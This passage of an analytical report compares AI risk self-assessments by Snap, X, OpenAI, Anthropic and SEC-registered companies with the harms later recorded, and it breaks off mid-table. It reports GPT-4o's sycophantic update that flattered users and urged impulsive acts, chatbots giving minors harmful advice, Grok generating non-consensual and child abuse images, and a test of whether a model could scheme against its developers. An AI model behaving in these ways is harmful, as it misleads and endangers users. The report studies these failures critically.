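The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order or a fine. It had proposed ordering Snap to write a proper DPIA, which Snap had since done. In its closing statement, the ICO (2024) said the investigation should be a "warning shot for industry". The decision covers compliance as of 22 November 2023, so it does not determine whether earlier versions of the DPIA broke the law during the nearly nine months My AI had been running.

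The ICO assessed how thorough Snap had been and did not check whether its predictions were right. Snap predicted, for instance, that people would "if anything" be more tentative about sharing sensitive information with My AI than with a traditional search service. The ICO made no finding on whether this was reasonable, although there were signs in Snap's own log of problems from April to June 2023 that users were sharing such information. The decision cites a High Court ruling that requires reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry. Under that standard, a DPIA can be lawful even if its predictions turn out to be wrong.

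### Allegations about My AI since 2024

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. The FTC cited alleged risks and harms to young users but did not publish the complaint. In June 2025, Utah sued Snap, alleging among other things that My AI had given accounts registered to minors harmful advice, such as how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Neither the referral nor the lawsuit is a finding that Snap did anything wrong.

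Snap's fifth DPIA covered this kind of harm well. The first of its seven general risks was that My AI might give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading answers, and Snap rated the chance of teenagers seeing inappropriate content as probable before accounting for precautions.

It is much harder to say whether "medium" was the right residual rating. It would help to know how often My AI gave teenagers such answers, and whether it still did so after Snap introduced the precautions the rating relied on. A few troubling conversations among millions of users could fit a low, medium or high rating, because Snap didn't attach a number to any of these ratings.

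### The duty to assess a new feature

Snap had to write a DPIA because My AI used personal data. The proceedings against X over Grok's images are mostly based on laws about what people see and share online. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to elections, public health and children. Platforms must also do an assessment before launching any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks, and must send the European Commission a report.

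The UK's Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and of the risks to children. A service must update its assessment before making any significant change, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

Each of these duties depends on the company first deciding whether a feature's impact is critical, whether a change is significant or, for a DPIA, whether a high risk is likely. If it decides the answer is no, it may write nothing further, so the most optimistic self-ratings are the least likely to leave a record.

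Annual DSA reports are also less specific than DPIAs. In its DPIA, Snap rated the risks of My AI alone, whereas in a DSA report a platform rates each kind of harm across its whole service. Such a rating mostly reflects ordinary posts, so it can obscure the risks of a new chatbot.

### How X rated the risks before the Grok images

The third annual report under the DSA from X (2025) is dated August 2025 and covers July 2024 to June 2025. For each kind of harm, X estimated the inherent risk, meaning the risk if it took no precautions. It then graded its controls and worked out the residual risk. Four of the 13 results were:

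| Kind of harm | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | High | Defined | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Copyright infringement | Low | Defined | Low |

X put child sexual abuse material in the same residual risk class as copyright infringement, even though it rated the severity high and the probability "likely to almost certain". The low residual rating depends entirely on X's controls, which X graded "managed" because they were well defined, formalised and regularly managed. That grade doesn't measure how much abuse material gets past the controls. Many of the figures that might help, such as the number of accounts X suspended, are blank in the published version.

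One important control compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This can catch a picture that has circulated before, but one a chatbot has just made has no fingerprint on file. X listed other detection tools, though the published version leaves out much of how they work. X said it had no proactive enforcement for non-consensual nudity, so it gave those controls the lower grade of "defined".

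X wrote that new generative models might increase the spread of child abuse material and gender-based violence, and its rules banned AI-generated abuse images. It therefore covered both kinds of harm that followed. But it treated AI mainly as a tool outsiders might use to create material that they would then post on X. It did not discuss the possibility that a chatbot on its own platform would create the material for them.

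None of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The 2023 omission means little because a European Commission press release, reproduced by IT-Online, dates Grok's deployment on the platform to 2024. The 2025 omission is harder to justify because that report covers a period when Grok was already part of the service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed all three Grok variants because each is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on that argument.

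### The images and X's response

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people with a short text prompt, and many asked it to undress them. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% showed people whom a Google AI model classified as appearing to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that there were 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images, according to Vergnolle.

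X first blamed its users, warning that it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. As the backlash grew, X admitted "lapses in safeguards", according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. By 14 January, X had announced that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but had announced no changes to the separate chatbot. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

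These events count against X's ratings but don't clearly refute them. X had rated gender-based violence as a bigger residual risk than child abuse material, and the images are consistent with that order, since far more of them showed adults than children. Thousands of abuse images are hard to reconcile with a "low" risk, but X never said how many images "low" would allow. Its ratings also covered a period that ended six months before these events. It would be much fairer to test a pre-launch assessment of Grok's image editing, if X wrote one.

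### What regulators are investigating

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. It said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that these risks "seem to have materialised". It is also investigating whether X carried out the required assessment of Grok's features before deploying them and sent it to the Commission.

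In its 2025 report, X wrote in general terms that all its products go through safety checks before launch and that it has a process for assessing features likely to have a critical impact. If X applied that process to Grok, it should have a document to show the Commission. If it decided that Grok's impact was not critical, that decision was a self-rating, and the images suggest it was a very poor one.

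The UK communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X's assessments of illegal content and of risks to children were suitable and sufficient, and whether X protected its users. When X restricted the Grok account, Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open. The law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that the ICO has started its own investigation.

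The Commission had not reached a decision as of early December 2026. Ofcom's page for its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, still listed the case as open. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for matters unrelated to Grok's images, namely deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

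### An assessment revised under pressure and one allegedly never made

Snap's first DPIA lacked detail, but the ICO could still check it. The ICO could compare the pop-up notice Snap described with the one users saw, and ask why Snap had planned no extra measures for teenagers when it considered them to be at greater risk. Snap rewrote the assessment within about nine months of the launch. For Grok, the Commission must first establish whether X produced a pre-launch assessment and whether Grok is the kind of feature that needed one. More than ten months into the investigation, it has not published an answer.

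The comparison doesn't show that writing an assessment prevents harm. My AI mostly produces text, while Grok could edit photographs of strangers, so the two would probably have caused different amounts of harm regardless of what assessments their owners wrote. Snap also made its main improvements after launch. ArriveCAN's assessment came late too, and the first versions of both My AI and ArriveCAN reached the public without a thorough review.

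A proper assessment would very likely have caught the problem with Grok. Anyone testing an image editor on a social network would think of asking it to undress someone, and a few prompts would have shown whether it complied. This made the problem easier to find than the ArriveCAN fault, which lay in the connection between two programs. X had already named non-consensual nudity and child abuse material as risks, so it needed no unusual foresight to connect them with Grok.

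It is less certain whether X would have acted on the result. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, and she cites press reports that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the companies mainly lacked the will to act, and a more accurate forecast would not have helped much. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI "nudification" tools that takes effect in December 2026 and applies however low a provider rates its own risk.

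### Reviews of other platforms' assessments

X's risk ratings barely changed from 2023 to 2025. *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023) found that X's controls reduced most risks to a low or medium level, and the company reached almost the same conclusion in *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2024* (2024) and again in 2025. The only residual risk that changed between the 2024 and 2025 reports was the one to elections and civic debate, which X said had improved. X added an image-generating chatbot during this time. The risks may still have been stable, but ratings that barely change after such a large addition are unlikely to be much use for prediction.

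Civil society groups have found a similar lack of movement elsewhere. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed the large platforms' and search engines' second set of published reports, which came out in November 2025, for how they dealt with elections and public debate. The reviewers applied four benchmarks:

- whether a company considered risks arising from the design of its own service
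- how broadly it understood public debate
- whether readers could judge if its precautions worked
- how open it was about governance and the influence of outside groups

They found no substantive progress since the first set. Companies still attributed most risks to "bad actors" who misuse a service, rather than to the service. X took the same approach to child abuse material, which may help explain how it could write about AI-generated abuse without examining its own chatbot. The review covers only one area of risk, and it assesses the quality of the documents without comparing them with later incidents.

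Regulators have begun to compare platforms' risk assessments with the harms that occurred. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta had identified the risk from the start, but it remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual assessments, so the alleged failure is in how Meta rated the risk and responded to it. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In the UK, Ofcom opened its own *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)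 in October.

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often platforms get their ratings wrong. Regulators choose which companies to investigate, often after a scandal, so assessments that proved accurate attract little attention. The European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, publishes an overview of the most common risks and precautions across platforms. However, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, calls for a clearer account of how sources informed each part of the report.

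Outsiders who want to grade these risk assessments themselves often can't get the full documents. When a journalist asked for X's 2023 risk report, the Commission refused to examine it for possible release, presuming that disclosure might harm X's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman found that this was maladministration (*Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X*, 2025).

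DPIAs are even harder to study as a group, because organisations have no general duty to publish them. Snap's five are known mainly through the ICO's decision, and the ICO saw them only after Snap refused its first request.

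## OpenAI's pre-release rating of GPT-4o and the harms reported afterwards

In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's risk "medium" after testing whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Families have since sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who used its chatbot, ChatGPT, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI had discussed the possibility that people would come to rely on GPT-4o emotionally, but it had not rated that risk.

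### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains how the company planned to rate its most powerful models. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
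- persuasion
- model autonomy, which includes acquiring resources, copying itself and doing AI research without human help

OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category. For persuasion, a low rating meant that the model's output was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a medium rating meant that it was as convincing as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A high-rated model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative because research on catastrophic AI risk was so new.

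The levels mostly describe what a model could do if someone tried to misuse it. They don't include a probability that anyone will try, so nobody can check their calibration. OpenAI planned to test each model first without safeguards, using versions tailored to bring out the worst behaviour it knew of, and then with safeguards.

A low or medium score did not restrict release. OpenAI promised to tighten security against theft for any model that scored high before safeguards, and to hold back its release until safeguards reduced the score to medium. It also promised to stop developing any model that scored critical until safeguards reduced the score to high.

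OpenAI's staff ran the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision, which the board could reverse. Leadership also appointed the advisory group. In the framework, OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties but let the advisory group decide how often they took place.

### How GPT-4o scored

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model scored no higher than medium in any risk category. It published the details that August in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and limitations.

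| Category | Main tests | Results | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking-competition tasks, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, no college tasks and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| CBRN | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions about biological threats, plus automated tests | 69% on an automated test of practical knowledge | Low |
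| Persuasion, text | Articles and chatbots on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers | Beat the human writing in 3 of 12 cases, but not overall | Borderline medium |
| Persuasion, voice | Audio clips and conversations, compared with human ones | 78% of the human effect for clips and 65% for conversations | Low |
| Autonomy | Tasks involved in acquiring resources and copying itself, plus machine learning engineering | No successes in 100 trials of the first kind or 10 of the second | Low |

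The overall rating was the highest score in any category. GPT-4o was rated "medium" because its political writing did about as well as a professional's. A reader could easily mistake this for a rating of how risky ChatGPT was to use, which OpenAI had not tried to measure. The borderline score had no practical effect, since the framework allowed OpenAI to release low-rated and medium-rated models on the same terms.

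The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. It was a careful attempt to measure political persuasion, with a follow-up a week later that found little of the effect remained. It could not show what might happen to someone who talked to the model every night for months.

### What OpenAI wrote about emotional reliance

The system card also covers risks outside the four categories. More than 100 external testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, including content about self-harm. In OpenAI's tests of disallowed content, 95% of the model's text answers and 93% of its spoken answers were "not unsafe".

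In a separate discussion of effects on society, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these instances seemed benign but wanted to study how such attachments develop over longer periods. It noted that talking to an AI could reduce people's need for human contact, which might help lonely people but also affect healthy relationships. It added that a model able to remember personal details could encourage dependence.

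OpenAI did not give emotional reliance a level or a threshold, so under its framework no finding about it could have delayed the release. The framework included a process for adding categories as new dangers emerged. One of OpenAI's sample persuasion tests involved long one-to-one conversations with a "digital friend", but it was designed to measure whether the friend changed people's political views. If OpenAI had run it and also asked participants about loneliness, distress and time spent with other people, it would have had some evidence about emotional reliance.

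### The update OpenAI withdrew after four days

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April, the company began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

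OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour before the launch generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

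The user trial was a particularly poor guide because people tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model would probably do better in such a trial, at least for a while. The testers' vague unease was the more useful evidence, but OpenAI had no score for it and no rule that made it grounds for stopping a launch.

The catastrophic risk rating would not have helped either, because OpenAI runs those checks on models that might advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it had expected this update to be "fairly subtle". The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The model's name and published rating stayed the same while its behaviour changed, as happened with ArriveCAN.

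### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

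OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, it argued in court that Raine had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times. The family accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selectively from Raine's chats. The referrals don't settle the dispute, because a chatbot could repeatedly direct someone to help and still do harm in its other replies.

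Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, and the OECD's monitor recorded them as an AI incident in *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025). Five of the first eight cases concern deaths and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The other plaintiffs allege psychological harm, such as ChatGPT reinforcing their delusions.

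In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge was still organising the litigation in August, when he approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

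Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (analysed in Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, which are another kind of self-rating. Florida had sued in June, and Texas has brought a similar case, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Private plaintiffs filed further suits in the same October week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

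All of these remain allegations, and the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT contributes to a death. At the global average of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 45,000 suicides a year among 500 million people who had never used a chatbot. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate among its users. The evidence in individual cases, especially the chat transcripts, will be more useful for judging whether the model made things worse for a particular person.

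A company's own statements about risk may also matter in court. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a separate wrongful-death case to proceed alongside the California cases. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Plaintiffs could use the system card's discussion of emotional reliance as evidence that OpenAI knew of that risk. This could discourage candid self-ratings, since a company that records fewer risks gives plaintiffs less to cite.

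### Whether the rating was wrong or measured something else

The alleged harms don't contradict GPT-4o's low ratings for hacking, weapons or autonomy, because they involve none of those capabilities and the framework was about events on a far larger scale than an individual death.

Persuasion is harder to assess, because several plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged someone to end their life, which resembles persuading a person to act against their own interest. But OpenAI reserved its critical level for a model that could do this to almost anyone, and it tested for average effects on political opinion. Such a study can easily miss a severe effect on a small number of vulnerable people. If a model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, that would be 50,000 people among 500 million weekly users, but a survey of 3,800 people would probably not include any such user.

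The rating also measured GPT-4o's capability to help someone who wanted to cause harm, whereas sycophancy is a tendency. Most of the lawsuits don't allege that anyone wanted harm, and instead concern how the model behaved in ordinary use. Agreeing with a person in distress takes very little skill, so a weak model could be worse in this respect than a powerful one.

So the four ratings may well have been right about what they measured, but OpenAI's choice of what to measure looks worse. Its general safety tests could also block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and none of them tracked sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI now considers this gap a mistake. After the April update, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. It also said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply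 personal advice had not been "a primary focus".

The original choice is defensible, because a catastrophe could kill far more people than a sycophantic chatbot, and a framework that rated every conceivable harm might give none of them enough attention. OpenAI's general safety tests also covered how its models answered questions about suicide. But emotional reliance was a foreseeable risk, since the company had described it in print eight months before the update.

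The case also shows how much a coverage score depends on which document a researcher reads. Emotional dependence falls outside the framework's four categories, but OpenAI named it in the system card. A researcher who counted the card would credit OpenAI with foreseeing the harm, although this foresight had no effect on the release.

### Claude Opus 4 and the absence of biological incidents

Anthropic, a rival developer, rated a model high-risk in one category and later reported serious misuse in another. Its 2025 policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for the first time because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model definitely could. The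 protections included real-time filters for weapons-related content in conversations and tighter security against theft of the model.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for cyber espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic's policy at the time treated cyber operations as a danger to investigate but set no threshold for stricter safeguards.

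Incident counts alone don't show that Anthropic worried about the wrong danger, partly because the filters may have stopped people who would otherwise have misused the model (the safeguard effect). Biological attacks are also so rare that their absence would prove very little even without filters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Opus 4 adds a 1% chance of an attack each year or that it adds no risk. After a year without an attack, the observer should lower the probability that Opus 4 adds risk from 50% to about 49.7%.

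A cyberattack is also easier to detect, because it leaves traces in the victims' computers and the attackers' accounts, while a person who asks about a pathogen, gets refused and gives up may never appear in any public record. Expert trials of the model without its filters and records of how often the filters blocked a serious attempt would provide better evidence about the rating.

The espionage campaign shows that Claude could cause serious harm in an area where Anthropic had not set a formal threshold, much as GPT-4o did if the plaintiffs are right. It is weaker evidence about the Opus 4 rating, because Claude Code can run on several of Anthropic's models.

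### How the ratings have changed, and who checks them

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It replaced the four levels with two thresholds, high and critical, and narrowed the main categories to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, and said it would deal with that risk through its usage rules and other policies.

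This version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The deaths in the lawsuits, taken together, are far below that threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with smaller harms, and it said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which are much closer to the situations in the lawsuits than a survey on politics. The framework still has no level for harms like those in the lawsuits, or for everyday fraud, bias or invasions of privacy.

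Anthropic replaced its own policy in February 2026. The new version relies more on regular risk reports, in which the company describes its models' capabilities and safeguards and argues how much danger remains. Like OpenAI's ratings, these reports are about catastrophic risks, so they don't cover a user's emotional dependence on Claude. A written argument gives critics more to examine than a one-word rating such as "medium", but it is harder to compare across models or to score against later events.

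The state lawsuits of October 2026 may eventually provide a more direct test of such ratings, because they also involve a kind of harm much closer to what the frameworks measure. Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawsuits accuse OpenAI over autonomous agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, citing the company's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

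Outside checks have been partial. After releasing the text version of GPT-4o, OpenAI brought in two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research. METR tested the model on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in autonomous capabilities over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its developers in a catastrophic way. Both results fit the low autonomy rating, but neither group examined persuasion or emotional reliance. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and the company chooses the reviewers.

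Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing new models, but it doesn't require an independent audit. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them itself, so it can check a developer's rating, but no law requires it to do so before a model is released.

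## Company filings and model cards compared with recorded AI incidents

Individual cases such as ArriveCAN and Grok can't show how often organisations foresee the harm their AI causes. Two studies with much larger samples compare kinds of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues used reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Rao and colleagues used model cards, the short documents in which developers describe an AI model and its limitations. Both usually name risks without giving a level or a probability, so they are mainly useful for measuring which kinds of risk organisations mention.

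### What companies have to tell investors

Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks in the "Risk Factors" section of their annual reports. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's securities. Companies can face legal liability for misstatements and misleading half-truths, so they have reason to word these disclosures carefully. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

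Under this standard, known as financial materiality, a company has to disclose harm to other people only if the harm could also cost the company enough to matter to investors, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. A company can therefore foresee a harm and leave it out of its filings. Defenders of the standard argue that harms to others eventually become costs for the company, which would bring them into the filings. Supporters of "double materiality" want companies to also report their effects on people, even if those effects never cost the company anything.

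### How the study matched incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues combined incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used a system involved in at least one incident.

Before an incident, a company can disclose only the kind of harm that might occur. The researchers therefore sorted both the incidents and the disclosed risks into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn from published frameworks. The types include discrimination, security vulnerabilities, and false or misleading information. An incident counts as previously disclosed if the company's last annual report before the incident, or a quarterly report between the two, mentioned an AI risk of the same type.

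Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk type before or after that incident.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each incident and each passage that mentioned AI, and supported every label with a quotation. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently repeated part of the work. A human coder also checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, and agreed closely with Opus. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages. The human checks are better evidence that the labels are accurate than the agreement between the two models, which come from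 the same company and may make the same mistakes.

Many of the matches between disclosures and incidents are loose. The researchers had two models read a sample of 94 incidents whose type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident. In 89 of them, the passage described the harm that occurred, but almost half of these matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat made things up in long conversations, the matching warning was "AI algorithms may be flawed," which would fit almost any mistake by almost any AI system. Tesla's filings were much more specific and described crashes that had occurred with its driver-assistance system switched on.

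Most incidents dropped out of the comparison. In 6,771 cases, no company involved was registered with the SEC. OpenAI is among the unregistered companies, although the researchers link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Another 329 incidents had no suitable filing either before or after, which left 1,901. Deliberate misuse made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those that remained, partly because the records often don't name the company behind the tool. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well companies anticipate criminals' use of their products.

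### Half of the incidents were of an undisclosed type

Each of the 1,901 incidents has one of four outcomes. In this table, "after" means in the company's next annual or quarterly report, or in a separate filing about the incident.

| Outcome | Type disclosed before? | Type disclosed after? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
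| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 852 incidents, or 44.8%. The result depends on how finely the risks are divided. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the share of missed incidents fell from 50% to 42%. When they counted a mention of any AI harm as a match, it fell to 26%. About a quarter of the incidents would therefore count as missed under any set of categories, because the companies involved had not disclosed any AI harm.

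### Failures that cost the company and harms to the public

Coverage varies widely by type of harm. The researchers grouped malfunctions, false outputs and security attacks as "system failures". Companies had disclosed the relevant type of harm before 62% of these incidents, or 67% if we include later disclosure. The figures are 1% and 2% for "social system harms", which are damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies missed all 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem.

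We would expect roughly this pattern if companies mainly disclosed risks that were financially material to them. A car crash has an identifiable victim who can sue, and it may put off other customers. When a search engine draws readers away from newspapers, much of the harm falls on a public that has no obvious legal claim. Fraud also fits this explanation, because the victims bear the losses and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Companies missed 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, many of which involved outsiders misusing a system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook.

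The filings also tend to describe harm to the company rather than to others. Of 383 disclosed incidents in the category "AI safety, failures and limitations", 245 matched passages that mentioned only harm to the company, such as liability or reputational damage.

Some results are harder to explain this way. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, although some of these incidents involved injured workers or products that failed their users. This is possibly because a single incident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. If so, a smaller company with the same foresight could disclose the relevant risk before a much larger share of its incidents.

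Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but did not observe what the incidents cost them or what their staff believed. If a filing omitted the risk behind an incident, the company may not have seen the danger, or its lawyers may have judged it immaterial. The company may also have named the risk in another document. Alphabet and Meta, for example, must assess risks to elections under the Digital Services Act, so the omission of those risks from their US filings is weak evidence that they never considered them.

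### Disclosure spread after ChatGPT

Coverage improved quickly, with the share of missed incidents falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For discriminatory or toxic outputs that demean groups of people, the share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, it barely changed, from 99% to 96%.

Companies seem to have disclosed AI risks more in response to the general attention to AI than to their own experience. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company disclosed a type of AI risk for the first time. Companies began to disclose many types at once after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 94% of these first disclosures fell in 2023 or later. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. A company that copies a standard list of AI risks from its competitors will cover more incidents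 without learning anything about its own products, so wider coverage may not mean that companies have become better at foreseeing harm.

Tesla is the main exception. It had disclosed the type of risk involved before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% at Alphabet and 41% at Meta. It began warning about driver-assistance failures in February 2016. Tesla's task was easier because crashes are an obvious risk for a car that helps to steer itself, while Alphabet's search engine, video site and chatbot can cause harm in more varied ways. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had previously disclosed the type of risk for 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies.

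Companies also covered more incidents when they had built the system. Those that only provided the AI covered 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for those that both provided and used it and 24% for those that only used it. Companies that only used the AI may know less about a system someone else built, or they may think AI failures are already included in a general warning about faulty products, which the study would not count.

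### Filings rarely changed after an incident

If companies treated their risk disclosures as forecasts, we would expect them to revise the text when something went wrong. They seldom did. After the 845 covered incidents, the next filing looked like this:

| What happened to the relevant passage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
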